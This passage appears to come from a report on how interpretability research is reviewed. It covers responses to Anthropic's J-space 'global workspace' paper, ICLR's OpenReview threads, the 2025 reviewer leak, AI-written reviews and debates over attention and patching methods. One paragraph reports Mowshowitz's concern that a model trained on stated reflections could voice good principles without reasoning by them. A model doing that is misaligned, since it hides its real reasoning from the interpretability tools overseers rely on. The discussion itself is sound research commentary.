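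Nearly every addition made the J-space look more like the human workspace. This is unsurprising, since a theory's founders tend to propose tests that follow from it. None of the additions compared the theory with a rival account of the same data. The drafts circulated privately, so readers cannot tell whether the exchange made any claim more cautious.

### The uninvited responses

The consciousness researcher Erik Hoel, in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*, attacked the framing that the invited commentators mostly accepted. Scientists test a theory of consciousness by comparing its predictions with what people report. If a theory defines consciousness as the information available for report, its predictions and the reports have the same source, so they can never conflict. Hoel calls this strict dependency and considers such theories unfalsifiable. Because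 the J-lens measures how activations affect what the model will say, Hoel thinks almost everything in the paper follows from reportability. In his view, "ignition" is just the point at which the model commits to an interpretation.

This is a serious objection to using the J-space as evidence of consciousness, but a weaker one to the experiments themselves. They could have found that the reasoning ran through the other 90% of the activations, or that the swap from Spanish to French changed the language of the continuation. Some predictions did fail. When Gurnee and colleagues tried the same swaps across sixteen kinds of question, only 76 of 192 gave the expected answer. If the results followed from the definition of the lens, the swaps would hardly fail that often. Butlin and colleagues had considered a milder version of Hoel's point and concluded that nobody could have predicted this set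 of effects from the way the lens works.

Hoel's objection about the layers is stronger. Gurnee and colleagues divide them into an early "sensory" block, a middle "workspace" and a late "motor" block, where the J-lens mostly shows the next word. They admit that they drew the late boundary somewhat after the fact. Without it, Hoel argues, the workspace would include whatever the model is about to say. The clean three-block pattern also appears only for Sonnet 4.5. Someone at the AI company Prime Intellect analyzed open models and found no such pattern. Hoel cites this analysis but is careful not to rely on it too heavily.

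Nanda's team had seen much the same thing in Qwen. Nanda treats the untidy bands as a partial replication, while Hoel treats them as a possible refutation. The paper acknowledges that the transitions are more gradual in some models, and that sampling only some of the layers makes them look sharper than they are. Nanda and Hoel are interpreting the same evidence, but they disagree about how much the claim depends on three distinct blocks.

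Hoel also complains that the paper is unlikely to go through peer review and that hints of consciousness help a company attract staff and customers. The motive may be real, but it isn't evidence about whether the experiments are right.

The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *No Space Like J-Space*, was much more favourable and worried mainly about what people would do with the discovery. Gurnee and colleagues had trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect, and its behaviour then improved in conversations without interruptions. Mowshowitz feared that under enough pressure a model would learn to state good thoughts without using them, which would break the link between speech and reasoning that the J-lens depends on. He also opposed steering the J-space of models in public use. The invited commentators raised neither concern. Nanda called the training method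 very cool, and Dehaene and Naccache mentioned it with approval.

Mowshowitz quotes a commentator called antra, who says the lens will miss tendencies such as a writing style, because these may shift the odds of thousands of words slightly without making any single word stand out. Antra adds that the lens's averages come from passages of 128 tokens, which leaves out any mechanism that operates only in longer texts.

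In *J-Space*, an explainer from Hugging Face, Louapre compares the J-lens with other tools and reproduces a small example on an open model. Louapre concludes that Anthropic's work doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experience.

A reader ran a more demanding test in the comments on Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a forum copy of the invited essay. The reader fixed the criteria in advance, then tested whether a publicly released J-lens for a smaller Qwen model could detect when the model had silently followed a hint. The lens scored 0.746 and a simple method based on word frequencies scored 0.690, a smaller difference than the margin the reader had set.

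Nanda had expected many false positives. The reader reported none because the lens scored only 0.591 on control examples with nothing to find, which the reader called chance. But if a score of 0.5 represents guessing, as it does for most scores of this type, the reported interval of 0.532 to 0.659 lies just above chance. The result comes from one test of one model, but it fits Nanda's view that the J-lens is better for suggesting hypotheses about a model than for confirming them.

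### Which objections came from whom

The table covers objections from the three invited essays and the uninvited responses above.

| Raised only by invited commentators | Raised by both | Raised only by uninvited commentators |
|---|---|---|
| Accessible representations may not form a single stream | The J-space lacks the modules and recurrent loops of the brain's workspace | A theory built on reportability is unfalsifiable |
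| Counting active tokens may give the wrong capacity | The division into layers is less clean in other models | The late boundary of the workspace is partly after the fact |
| Related word directions could imitate two-step reasoning | The method of selection may explain why J-space directions are so influential | Training on stated reflections could separate what a model says from how it reasons |
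| Removing "fake" and similar words also changes what the model writes | Some concepts do not correspond to a single token | Developers may steer the J-space of models in public use |
| Consciousness may need a living body | | A lens built from short passages misses mechanisms that need long ones |
| | | The company benefits from the framing, and no journal has reviewed the paper |

The invited objections are mostly about what the experiments establish, and several include a test that would settle them. Uninvited commentators were more willing to question the theory, the company's motives and the uses of the method. Early access probably explains some of this difference, since people who could talk to the researchers had good reason to propose experiments, while a blogger could only assess the finished paper.

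### How independent the commentators were

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, says that the company invited the commentary. Gurnee and colleagues thank 23 outsiders for feedback on earlier versions, including all seven commentators, who had therefore helped improve the work they later assessed in public.

Most of the commentators also had reasons to welcome the result. The paper applied Dehaene and Naccache's own theory to a new kind of system, and they had long held that machines could be conscious. Butlin and Long had called for this kind of research in 2023. They had also written a 2024 report on AI welfare with Kyle Fish, who later co-wrote a paper on emotion concepts with several of the workspace paper's authors, including Gurnee and Lindsey. Nanda had worked on the first paper of the Transformer Circuits Thread and already believed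 in something like a cognitive space. But he now works for a competitor, and he took no position on the philosophical claim.

None of this makes their judgements wrong. Hoel was no more neutral, since he had predicted this problem with workspace theories before the paper came out and is setting up an organisation to develop better theories. But Anthropic chose commentators with one set of prior views and published their commentaries beside its paper.

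The choice of commentators mattered most for the philosophical claim. Michael Graziano, whose attention schema theory offers another account of consciousness, is among the 23 people who gave feedback, but he wrote none of the published essays. Dehaene and Naccache write that attention schema and higher-order theories give fewer concrete guidelines about what to look for in a model, but no advocate of those theories had the chance to respond in an essay published alongside theirs.

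The document contains no replies from Gurnee and colleagues. They answered the commentaries in the revised paper, so readers can see which suggestions they adopted but seldom why they did not adopt others. For example, they do not say in the document whether they accept the distinction between a set and a stream. Distill's discussion article, by contrast, printed a reply to every comment.

A sympathetic reading is that Anthropic's invitations brought expert scrutiny that a conference could not have obtained. Two leading neuroscientists spent weeks on the paper and prompted new experiments, four philosophers and consciousness researchers identified a gap between the evidence and the title, and a competitor's team tried to replicate the work and published its failures. Nanda, Dehaene and Naccache also posted their essays on other sites, so Anthropic is unlikely to have quietly edited them.

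On a less sympathetic reading, the essays lent authority to a contested framing. General readers who learn that the theory's founders consider the work a landmark may not notice that these founders are judging an application of their own theory. The only commentator from interpretability declined to judge the comparison, and Butlin and colleagues accepted the term "global workspace" but doubted that the evidence showed one in the traditional sense. Anthropic's fame may have influenced all the commentators, invited or not, but only experiments that hide authors' names could measure that influence.

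Both readings fit the record because they concern different claims. The scientific and methodological claims received serious scrutiny, including attempts to disprove them. Among the invited commentators on the philosophical claim, those already committed to the theory gave detailed advice, Eleos raised useful reservations, and one abstained. The most direct challenge to the philosophical claim came from Hoel, whose criticism Anthropic's readers had to find on their own.

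## OpenReview threads on interpretability papers

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, publishes each paper and its reviews on the same page. The organisers assign the reviewers, so authors cannot invite sympathetic ones, and rejected papers stay online with their reviews even if their authors object. These review threads are therefore the best public record of how ordinary reviewers treat interpretability papers, including rejected ones.

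### How a thread runs

Under the 2026 rules, ICLR ran each thread as follows:

1. Authors uploaded an anonymous paper of up to nine pages in late September. They could also post it elsewhere under their own names.
2. Anonymous reviewers wrote their reviews, and ICLR published them by 11 November.
3. For about three weeks, authors could reply and upload new versions, with a tenth page for new results. Anyone with an account could comment, but outsiders had to give their names.
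4. The reviewers and an area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, discussed each paper in private. The area chair then wrote a meta-review.
5. ICLR announced its decisions in late January and revealed the authors of all papers, including rejected ones. Authors could withdraw a paper but could not delete it.

Each paper usually gets three to five reviews. Reviewers give an overall score and rate the paper's soundness, presentation and contribution, as well as their own confidence. In 2024 and 2025 the overall score could be 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10, with 5 just below the bar for acceptance and 6 just above it.

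The public record on OpenReview is incomplete. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, point out that OpenReview displays only the final version of a review, so a reviewer who raises a score from 3 to 8 overwrites the 3. To keep the original scores, they had to save them on the day ICLR released them. They also report that earlier versions of the papers remain available, whereas *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) states that ICLR does not preserve the versions that reviewers saw. Distill's repositories made it much easier to trace a change in a paper to a reviewer's objection.

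### NeurIPS and TMLR

*ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (Rao, Payan and colleagues, 2025) calls NeurIPS's peer review policy partially open and ICLR's fully open.

| | ICLR | NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|
| When the public sees the reviews | Before the authors reply | After the decisions |
| Rejected papers | Stay public with their reviews | Public only if the authors choose |
| When outsiders can comment | From the release of the reviews | After the decisions, on public papers only |

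NeurIPS also moves faster than ICLR. In 2026 it gave authors five days to write a rebuttal and another week for discussion. A new control experiment on a large model might fit into ICLR's three weeks, but it would be hard to finish in five days.

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that accepts submissions all year, also runs on OpenReview. Its reviewers judge whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested, but they do not have to find the work important. That suits exploratory research, whose importance may not be clear for years. Accepted papers carry a link to their reviews on the first page, and rejected submissions normally stay on the site without their authors' names.

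More openness may go with slightly better reviews. Rao and colleagues used a language model to assess 4,244 reviews from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022. Reviews from ICLR, the more open conference, were about 6.5% more correct and 2.2% more complete, with no significant difference in how well reviewers backed up their criticisms. The two conferences differ in more than openness, so this is only weak evidence that openness improves reviews.

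### How often outsiders comment

Public comment was part of OpenReview's original appeal, but most people do not use it. Rao and colleagues surveyed 2,385 people involved in machine-learning conferences, and about 30% of the authors said that comments from people other than their reviewers had helped them improve a paper. In a similar survey in 2013, ICLR's first year on the site, about 60% had said so. A few respondents wrote that they rarely see public comments.

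Only 24% of respondents were comfortable commenting under their own names. Another 44% would comment only anonymously, and 32% were not comfortable commenting either way. ICLR's 2026 rule that outsiders must give their names therefore excludes most of the people who might otherwise have commented. But respondents also described authors using anonymous comments to praise their own papers, and rivals using them to attack competing ones.

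People do read the threads. About 75% of respondents sometimes found public reviews or comments useful on papers they had neither written nor reviewed.

Interpretability researchers also debate papers outside OpenReview, sometimes in the kind of exchange it was meant to host. On the forum LessWrong, readers of *A is for Absorption*, a paper on how sparse autoencoders fail, asked whether the failure also affects more general features. Joseph Bloom, a co-author, answered with specific examples.

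### Four papers on sparse autoencoders

In late 2024 the interpretability specialist Alice Rigg skimmed the titles of about 4,000 ICLR 2025 submissions and listed the relevant ones in a public spreadsheet. It shows their early scores and, for some, Rigg's excitement about the paper, rated on a scale up to 3. Four of these papers are about the same tool, but ICLR treated them differently.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupre la Tour and colleagues changed how the autoencoder limits the number of active features. The usual design penalises large feature strengths, while theirs keeps the k largest for each input and sets the rest to zero, so researchers can choose exactly how many features are active. Co-authors Gabriel Goh and Jeffrey Wu had themselves commented publicly, Goh in Distill's 2019 discussion and Wu on Anthropic's toy models.

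Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found that a feature that seems to have a clear meaning can fail to respond when it should. A simplified case shows why. Suppose a network represents "starts with S" by a direction s and "snake" by a direction n, at right angles and both of length one. On the word "snake", the activations are s + n. Two autoencoders could rebuild them perfectly:

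- One has entries for s and n. It uses both at strength 1, so the penalty on strengths is 2.
- The other has entries for s and for the combined direction (s + n)/√2. It uses only the second, at strength √2, so the penalty is about 1.41.

Training favours the solution with the lower loss. As a result, the entry for "starts with S" activates on other words but not on "snake", because the snake entry already encodes the first letter. Anyone who relied on the entry's name would be wrong about that word.

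*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, by Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, presents a pipeline in which language models write and then test descriptions of features, since people could not label millions of features by hand.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the error in sparse autoencoders' reconstructions of activations. They found that a linear function of the original activations could predict about half of this error and more than 90% of its size. Much of the error therefore has a regular structure that researchers might be able to explain.

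| Paper | Early scores | Average | Rigg's rating | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 3, 8, 8, 10, 10 | 7.8 | 2.2 | Oral presentation at ICLR 2025 |
| Chanin and colleagues | 3, 6, 8, 8 | 6.25 | None | Oral presentation at NeurIPS 2025 |
| Paulo and colleagues | 3, 3, 5, 8 | 4.75 | 2.0 | A second OpenReview entry, evidently a resubmission |
| Engels and colleagues | 3, 3, 3, 5 | 3.5 | 2.9 | Published in TMLR, April 2025 |

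The reviewers gave the paper on dark matter their lowest scores, and Rigg gave it the highest rating. Rigg found its numbers unremarkable but thought it had "nailed the novelty and relevance". TMLR published it about five months after ICLR released the reviewers' scores. Both venues may have been right by their own standards, because a paper can prove a modest claim without being among the third or so of submissions that a conference accepts.

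The paper on absorption is harder to explain that way. Its early average score was well above the 4.78 that Kargaran and colleagues report for all ICLR 2025 papers before rebuttals. ICLR did not publish it, but NeurIPS chose it for an oral presentation later the same year. By 2026, Jin, Wang and colleagues were treating absorption as a known fault and proposing a remedy in *C2R*. Rigg also overlooked the paper and gave it no excitement rating.

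The claim about absorption also grew between versions. The 2024 workshop abstract of *A Is for Absorption* reports experiments on one task, identifying a word's first letter, where the researchers know the right answer for every token. The NeurIPS abstract adds a cause, the pressure towards sparsity when some features are special cases of others. This is a real change in the analysis, so it meets the first of the three tests, but reviewers, forum readers or the authors' further work could each have prompted it.

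Later work criticized some of the measures these papers used. The pipeline from Paulo and colleagues became a common way to produce the interpretability scores that Heap and colleagues later questioned. ICLR accepted Heap and colleagues' paper for its 2026 conference, so its reviewers will accept a negative result about a popular method. *SAEBench* (2025) compared more than 200 autoencoders on eight evaluations and found that gains on the usual proxy measures do not reliably lead to better practical performance.

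### How far the reviewers disagreed

The standard deviation is the usual measure of spread. The average score for Gao and colleagues' paper is 7.8, and the five scores differ from it by −4.8, 0.2, 0.2, 2.2 and 2.2. The squares of these differences add up to 32.8. Dividing by one less than the number of reviews gives 8.2, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, 2.9. The same calculation gives 2.4 for Paulo and colleagues' paper.

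Scores for the same paper tended to differ more than the four papers' average scores did. The spread among reviewers of the same paper, pooled over all four papers, is 2.3 points, while the spread among the averages is 1.9.

Four papers chosen for their later fame are a poor sample, though. The first hundred rows of Rigg's spreadsheet contain 16 scored papers with "sparse autoencoders" in the title, and they give a similar result:

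| | Four papers | Sixteen papers |
|---|---|---|
| Spread among reviewers of the same paper | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Spread among the papers' averages | 1.9 | 1.3 |

Even if the 16 papers were equally good, their average scores would differ by chance. With about four reviews per paper, a standard deviation of 1.8 among reviewers would produce a standard deviation of about 0.9 among the averages. That is a variance of about 0.8, compared with an observed variance of about 1.6, so disagreement among reviewers could account for nearly half of the variance in the averages. The rest probably reflects differences that reviewers broadly agree on. Some of the disagreement is legitimate, since a theorist and an engineer can reasonably value the same paper differently.

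Rigg's ratings give a rough outside comparison. Across the 36 papers in those rows that have one, the correlation with the average ICLR score is only about 0.2, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The ratings reflect one person's excitement, which is different from quality and isn't a definitive standard, but they suggest that official scores are a poor guide to which papers will excite a specialist.

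The spreadsheet also shows that reviewers can know who wrote an anonymized paper. ICLR had hidden the names, but Rigg marked all four papers as having authors Rigg already knew, and noted that several submissions were reposts of public work. Other reviewers from the same small field could often have known too.

### What rebuttals change

These were early scores, and many ICLR scores change. *Paper Copilot* (2025) reports that the overall rating changed for 54.8% of ICLR 2025 papers during the rebuttal period. According to Kargaran and colleagues, 23% of individual review scores went up and 1% went down, which raised the average from 4.78 to 5.15. ICLR accepted 55.7% of the papers whose average rose, but only 7.8% of those whose average did not change.

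The best predictors of a change in a reviewer's score were the reviewer's own first score and the scores of the other reviewers. Many of the changes came within an hour of ICLR releasing the reviews, too early for most authors to have written anything useful. Evidence surely persuaded some reviewers, because replies that clarified a point with evidence were more likely to precede a higher score than vague defences were.

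Average disagreement between reviewers of the same paper also fell, by 9–10% overall and by 48% for papers that ICLR 2025 chose for oral presentation. Some of this may be deference to fellow reviewers, but the figure for orals partly reflects selection, since a paper is more likely to get an oral after its sceptical reviewer becomes more favourable. Kargaran and colleagues could not separate conformity from persuasion because they had no group of reviewers who never saw the other reviews.

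ICLR reviewers have made some interpretability claims more precise. A well-known paper about a circuit in the language model GPT-2 originally described its task as completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The experiments measured only whether the model rated "Mary" above "John", which can happen even when "Mary" is not a likely answer. One later reader recalled that the authors made this clear only near the end of the review, after a critical reviewer's efforts, and that the process also toned down other strong claims. The revised wording corrected what a reader would think the circuit does.

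Authors disagree about whether the extra work is worthwhile. In a survey by Rao and colleagues, about 33% of respondents felt that open review made them run unnecessary experiments, and 29% disagreed. Those who explained their complaint mostly blamed ICLR's unlimited back-and-forth, which a confidential conference could also allow.

### Objections that suit exploratory work badly

In principle, ICLR protects exploratory work from the most obvious unfair demands. In its reviewer guide, ICLR asks reviewers to consider what problem a paper tackles, whether its approach is well motivated, whether it supports its claims and whether it adds valuable knowledge. ICLR also tells them that failing to beat the best existing results is not by itself a reason to reject a paper, and that any extra experiments they request should be limited and should test results already in the paper.

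Those rules leave much to reviewers' judgement. Reviewers can easily take "valuable" to mean "useful now", which could count against a paper like the one on dark matter, since it offers neither a better autoencoder nor an application. A reviewer who asks for a benchmark risks the false rigour that Olah and Jermyn warned about, and the *SAEBench* results suggest that the risk is real. A control on a random network takes about as much work as a benchmark and tests the paper's actual claim.

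The guide's advice on earlier work causes a less obvious problem. It excuses authors from comparing their results with papers that exist only as preprints, and acknowledges that they may not know work outside peer-reviewed venues. This is fair to newcomers, but in interpretability the exemption covers everything on the Transformer Circuits Thread and most of the criticism on forums. A reviewer who follows the guide closely could therefore let a paper omit the best-known objection to its method.

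A public rejection can also count against later work. ICLR's guide offers two reviews as examples of good practice. One of them dismisses a paper that the submission cites, partly because ICLR had rejected that paper in 2018 and the reviewers had "highlighted serious issues". The dismissal may have been right, but it relies on the judgement of earlier reviewers.

In the survey by Rao and colleagues, 28% of authors said they sometimes avoid conferences that publish rejected papers. More than half of those who explained why feared that the next venue's reviewers would find the rejection and hold it against them. Another common reason was that the work was not yet complete. Some respondents thought this spared reviewers a lot of weak papers, while others regretted losing the chance to get early feedback. That loss may be considerable for exploratory research, since unfinished ideas often need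 criticism most. Distill's editors worried that their own standards had the same effect.

### The identity leak of November 2025

The ICLR system depends on keeping reviewers anonymous while publishing their reviews. In the survey, which closed in September 2025, about a third of respondents feared that someone could identify them from a published review. Among those who feared this most, 26% said they were less critical under open review and 17% said they were more critical. In the other groups, those who became more critical outnumbered those who became less critical. About 80% of all reviewers reported no change.

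On 27 November 2025, during the discussion period, ICLR learned of a bug in OpenReview that exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. OpenReview fixed it within about an hour, but by then a data set covering more than 10,000 submissions, or 45% of the conference, was circulating. The next morning the organisers found that one user had posted public comments on 600 papers, naming their reviewers. ICLR also reported that outsiders had harassed reviewers and offered them bribes, and that people might have known of the bug since 11 November, the day the reviews came out.

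ICLR deleted the comments, froze the discussion and gave every paper a new area chair. It also restored all reviews and scores to what they were at the start of the discussion period, in case anyone had changed them under pressure. The new area chairs then had to read the exchanges and judge what the reviewers would probably have concluded.

In its retrospective, ICLR wrote that the relation between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to earlier years, and took this as a sign that the approach had worked. This is only mildly reassuring, because many individual papers could have got a different result without changing the overall pattern. In the two previous years, score changes during the rebuttal period had pushed nearly 20% of papers out of the top 30%, roughly the share ICLR accepts.

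The reset also damaged the record. The 2026 threads, including the one for Heap and colleagues, should show scores from before any reply, next to discussions that may have changed the reviewers' minds. Researchers can easily miss this. For example, *Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026) describes the ICLR 2026 ratings it analyses as the ones that stood after author responses and discussion.

Because ICLR publishes its reviews, anyone with the leaked list could immediately match a name to a harsh review. The incident gives reviewers good reason to fear exposure. Publishing reviews did not cause the fault, though, and a confidential conference using the same software would have leaked names too.

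### Reviews written by AI

The share of ICLR reviews flagged as AI-written has grown too much for detector error to explain. *The AI Review Lottery* (2024) ran the detector GPTZero on seven years of ICLR reviews. It flagged 831 of the 58,662 reviews from 2018 to 2023 (1.4%) and 4,887 of the 28,028 from 2024 (17%). Reviewers wrote nearly all of the earlier reviews before ChatGPT existed, so 1.4% is a rough estimate of the detector's error rate. The study also found that AI-assisted reviews raised papers' scores and chances of acceptance.

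For its 2025 conference, ICLR also introduced an AI agent that read human reviews and suggested how reviewers could make them more constructive and easier to act on.

In 2026 ICLR let reviewers use a language model for help with writing if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. ICLR ran two detectors on all of its more than 75,000 reviews. When both classified a review as entirely AI-generated, ICLR told the area chair, who could weigh this along with other signs of poor quality. ICLR did not want to punish reviewers who had reached a sound judgement and used a model to phrase it.

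The AI-text detection company Pangram published labels for individual ICLR 2026 reviews. It labelled two reviews of a robot planning paper as fully AI-generated. Those reviews gave the paper scores of 8 and 4. The reviewer who gave it a 4 also chose the highest confidence level, which ICLR's form defines as being "absolutely certain" and having checked the mathematics carefully. If the label is right, that confidence rating would badly mislead readers of the thread about how much work went into the review.

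The best evidence specific to interpretability comes from a smaller venue. In *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*, Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026) studied the workshop they chair, where submissions rose from 143 in 2024 to 801 in 2026. Pangram's detector flagged at least one passage as AI-generated in half of the 2026 reviews, and flagged 17% of the reviews as AI-generated throughout. It classified almost every 2024 review as human-written.

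Arditi and colleagues also found 24 heavily AI-generated papers that had at least one AI-generated review and one human review, and the AI-generated reviews scored these papers 1.38 points higher on average. The comparison is between reviews of the same paper, so the gap cannot come from AI reviewers getting better papers. It does not show whether the model scores its own style higher or whether people who delegate their reviews are more lenient. In either case the extra points do not reflect quality, and they will affect the decision if an area chair averages the scores.

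Arditi and colleagues suggest publishing all submissions, including rejected ones, with their authors' names, so that people feel more responsible for what they submit. ICLR already does this, and in 2026 its organisers still found many submissions that cited nonexistent papers. The measure also puts pressure only on authors. A reviewer who has a language model write a review stays anonymous, while the review appears on the paper's public page under the authors' names.

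## Uninvited critiques and where errors were first caught

Some of the best-known criticism of interpretability came from people whom no editor, conference or laboratory had asked for it. They chose which claims to examine, and no acceptance decision depended on what they found. This makes them a useful comparison for organised public review. If they catch most of the serious errors, organised review matters less than one would think from its records.

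### Attention as an explanation

In the late 2010s, many text classifiers worked in three steps:

1. A recurrent network reads the text in both directions and produces a list of numbers, hₜ, for each word t.
2. An attention mechanism gives each word a weight αₜ. The weights add up to 1.
3. The classifier adds up the lists in proportion to the weights, Σαₜhₜ, and turns the sum into a prediction.

Researchers often coloured the words of a text by weight and presented the picture as an explanation of the prediction. If "waste" was brightly coloured in a bad film review, they took it to be the word that made the classifier call the review negative.

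In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. This was partly self-criticism, because one of the two had earlier presented attention as a source of interpretability. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should produce a different prediction.

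For the first test, they compared attention with how sensitive the output is to each word and how much it changes when the word is deleted. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), attention and sensitivity agreed at about 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on posts about hockey and baseball. In a simpler classifier that processes each word separately, the figure was about 0.65 on both.

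For the second test they froze the rest of the network and changed only the weights. Shuffling them often made little difference. For each text, they then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but moved the predicted probability by no more than 0.01. They found such weights for a large share of the texts. In one negative review, the original weights favoured "waste" and the new ones favoured "was", but the classifier gave the review a 0.01 chance of being positive with either set.

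This can happen because the network has already processed the whole review before it assigns any weights. Suppose the numbers for both words already encode that the review is negative, so that either word alone would give a score of −4.6. Any split of the weight between them then also gives −4.6, which the final step turns into a probability of 1/(1 + e^4.6), or 0.01. The exception was the diagnosis of diabetes from hospital notes. When the classifier predicted diabetes, changing the attention changed the answer, probably because a few words are enough to reveal the diagnosis.

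### The reply and the revision

Yuval Pinter and Sarah Wiegreffe raised the first objection in a Medium post. Wiegreffe had a stake because she had co-authored a paper on medical coding that Jain and Wallace list among those claiming that attention provides interpretability. Jain replied with another post, conceding that his paper with Wallace had assumed an explanation must be faithful without making this clear enough. He also asked why researchers show heatmaps of a handful of examples if attention weights mean nothing apart from the model that computes them.

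Jain and Wallace then revised the paper and thanked both critics. In the revised version, they check whether the two other measures of importance agree with each other (they mostly do, and better than either agrees with attention). They also admit that the substitute weights might be unlikely under the attention mechanism itself, and that a prediction may have several good explanations. They kept the title. A blog post had done as well as most of the formal reviews on record by the first of the three tests, which requires a changed claim or analysis.

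Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, turned the objections into experiments. They found the results on agreement between measures convincing and concentrated on the substitute weights. An average film review has 179 tokens, so someone who can set each weight freely has 179 numbers to adjust and only one output to match. Finding a solution under those conditions is no surprise, and no trained model had produced any of them. They proposed four checks:

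- Force all the weights to be equal. On the two news datasets, accuracy barely fell, so the classifier hardly needed attention there and nobody should use those datasets to settle the question.
- Train the same model eight times from different random starting points, to see how much attention varies anyway. For texts without diabetes it varied a great deal.
- Give the weights to a simple model that sees each word without its context, and see whether they help.
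- Train a complete rival model to copy the original's predictions while attending to different words. Its training minimises the difference in predictions minus λ times the difference in attention, where λ sets how much the second goal counts.

The table shows the third check, with scores from 0 to 1.

| Source of the simple model's weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
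|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| The original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| The rival model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original attention weights helped most on three of the four tasks, and the adversary's weights usually helped little. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that trained attention captures something meaningful that an adversary can't easily reproduce.

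That is fair, but it answers a different question from Jain and Wallace's. Good guide weights point to informative words but do not show that the original model relied on them. The rival model for full film reviews is rather good evidence for Jain and Wallace's side. At the setting used in the table, it scored 0.905 on the task, as well as the original, while its attention differed from the original's by 0.615 on a scale that ends at 0.69. So a properly trained model can reach the same predictions while attending to almost entirely different words. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that most of their curves support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, though they say the size of the original effect was considerably exaggerated.

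Much of the dispute was about the meaning of "explanation". Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020), in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, separate plausible explanations, which satisfy people, from faithful ones, which reflect what the model did. If a weather model predicted rain from a variable representing the thunder god's anger, an explanation based on that variable would be faithful but implausible.

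The two sides ended up with similar views. Jain and Wiegreffe wrote a paper on classifiers that first select their evidence and then use only that evidence. In a joint talk, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (2023), they agreed that attention in these older networks can be a faithful explanation, depending on the dataset and the model. They also showed that one of the 2019 plots supports either side, depending on whether one looks at the shape of the curve or at how small the differences are. By then the field had moved to transformers, where a model with 13 billion parameters produces about 160,000 attention patterns for a text of 100 tokens. Jain and Wiegreffe no longer thought attention was very useful for explaining single predictions.

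The critique still affects how researchers use attention. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several redesigns of attention that the critique inspired. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which examines why models use words they have been told to avoid, treats attention as a sign of where information may flow, not of what the model uses. The forbidden word received 1.1% of the attention when the model failed and 1.2% when it succeeded. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) cites both 2019 papers and still uses attention as an explanation, but checks it by deleting the sentences with the highest attention weights to see whether the prediction changes.

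### A patch that can create what it finds

The second exchange concerns a refinement of activation patching, the method of copying an activation from one run of a model into another. Copying a whole layer is crude, because a feature may occupy only one direction in it. Subspace patching copies just that direction. If v is a direction of length one, and the activations on two inputs are a and b, the patched activation is

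b + (v·a − v·b)v.

The patch changes only b's position along v. Researchers can find v with distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts the direction until the patch changes the model's answer in the intended way. The natural conclusion is that the model stores the feature along v.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this conclusion can be wrong. Their smallest example is a network that takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first value has no effect on the output. The second would, but it is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third. The table shows a run on 1 patched with values from a run on 5.

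| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched along h₃ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched along h₁ and h₂ together | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The last patch works perfectly without changing the value the network uses. The direction's information about the input comes from h₁, which varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. Its effect on the output comes from h₂, which is connected to it but dormant. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

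They expected the same thing in the MLP layers of transformers, which sit between the attention heads. In GPT-2 Small, such a layer computes 3,072 numbers, then compresses them to 768, so at least three quarters of the directions in it are disconnected. They tested this on the sentence-completion task from the well-known GPT-2 circuit paper, where the right answer is "Mary" and the wrong one is "John". That paper had found that the model tracks which name came first, and that the MLP layers contribute almost nothing. They ran DAS in one of those layers and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

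In the table, 0% means the patch left the model's preference for the correct name unchanged, 100% means the preference disappeared, and values above 100% mean it reversed.

| What they patched | Fall in preference | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| The DAS direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
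| The DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching one direction in the MLP layer had a far larger effect than patching the entire layer, and most of that effect disappeared when the part of the direction that should not matter was removed. The direction in the residual stream passed the same check. Makelov and colleagues therefore asked for more evidence than a successful patch, rather than rejecting the method, and thought patches in the residual stream were less prone to the problem.

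They also reported the illusion in factual recall. They used it to explain the older puzzle of why a small edit to a model's weights can change a fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored. Such an edit could work by activating a dormant pathway.

### The inventors' reply

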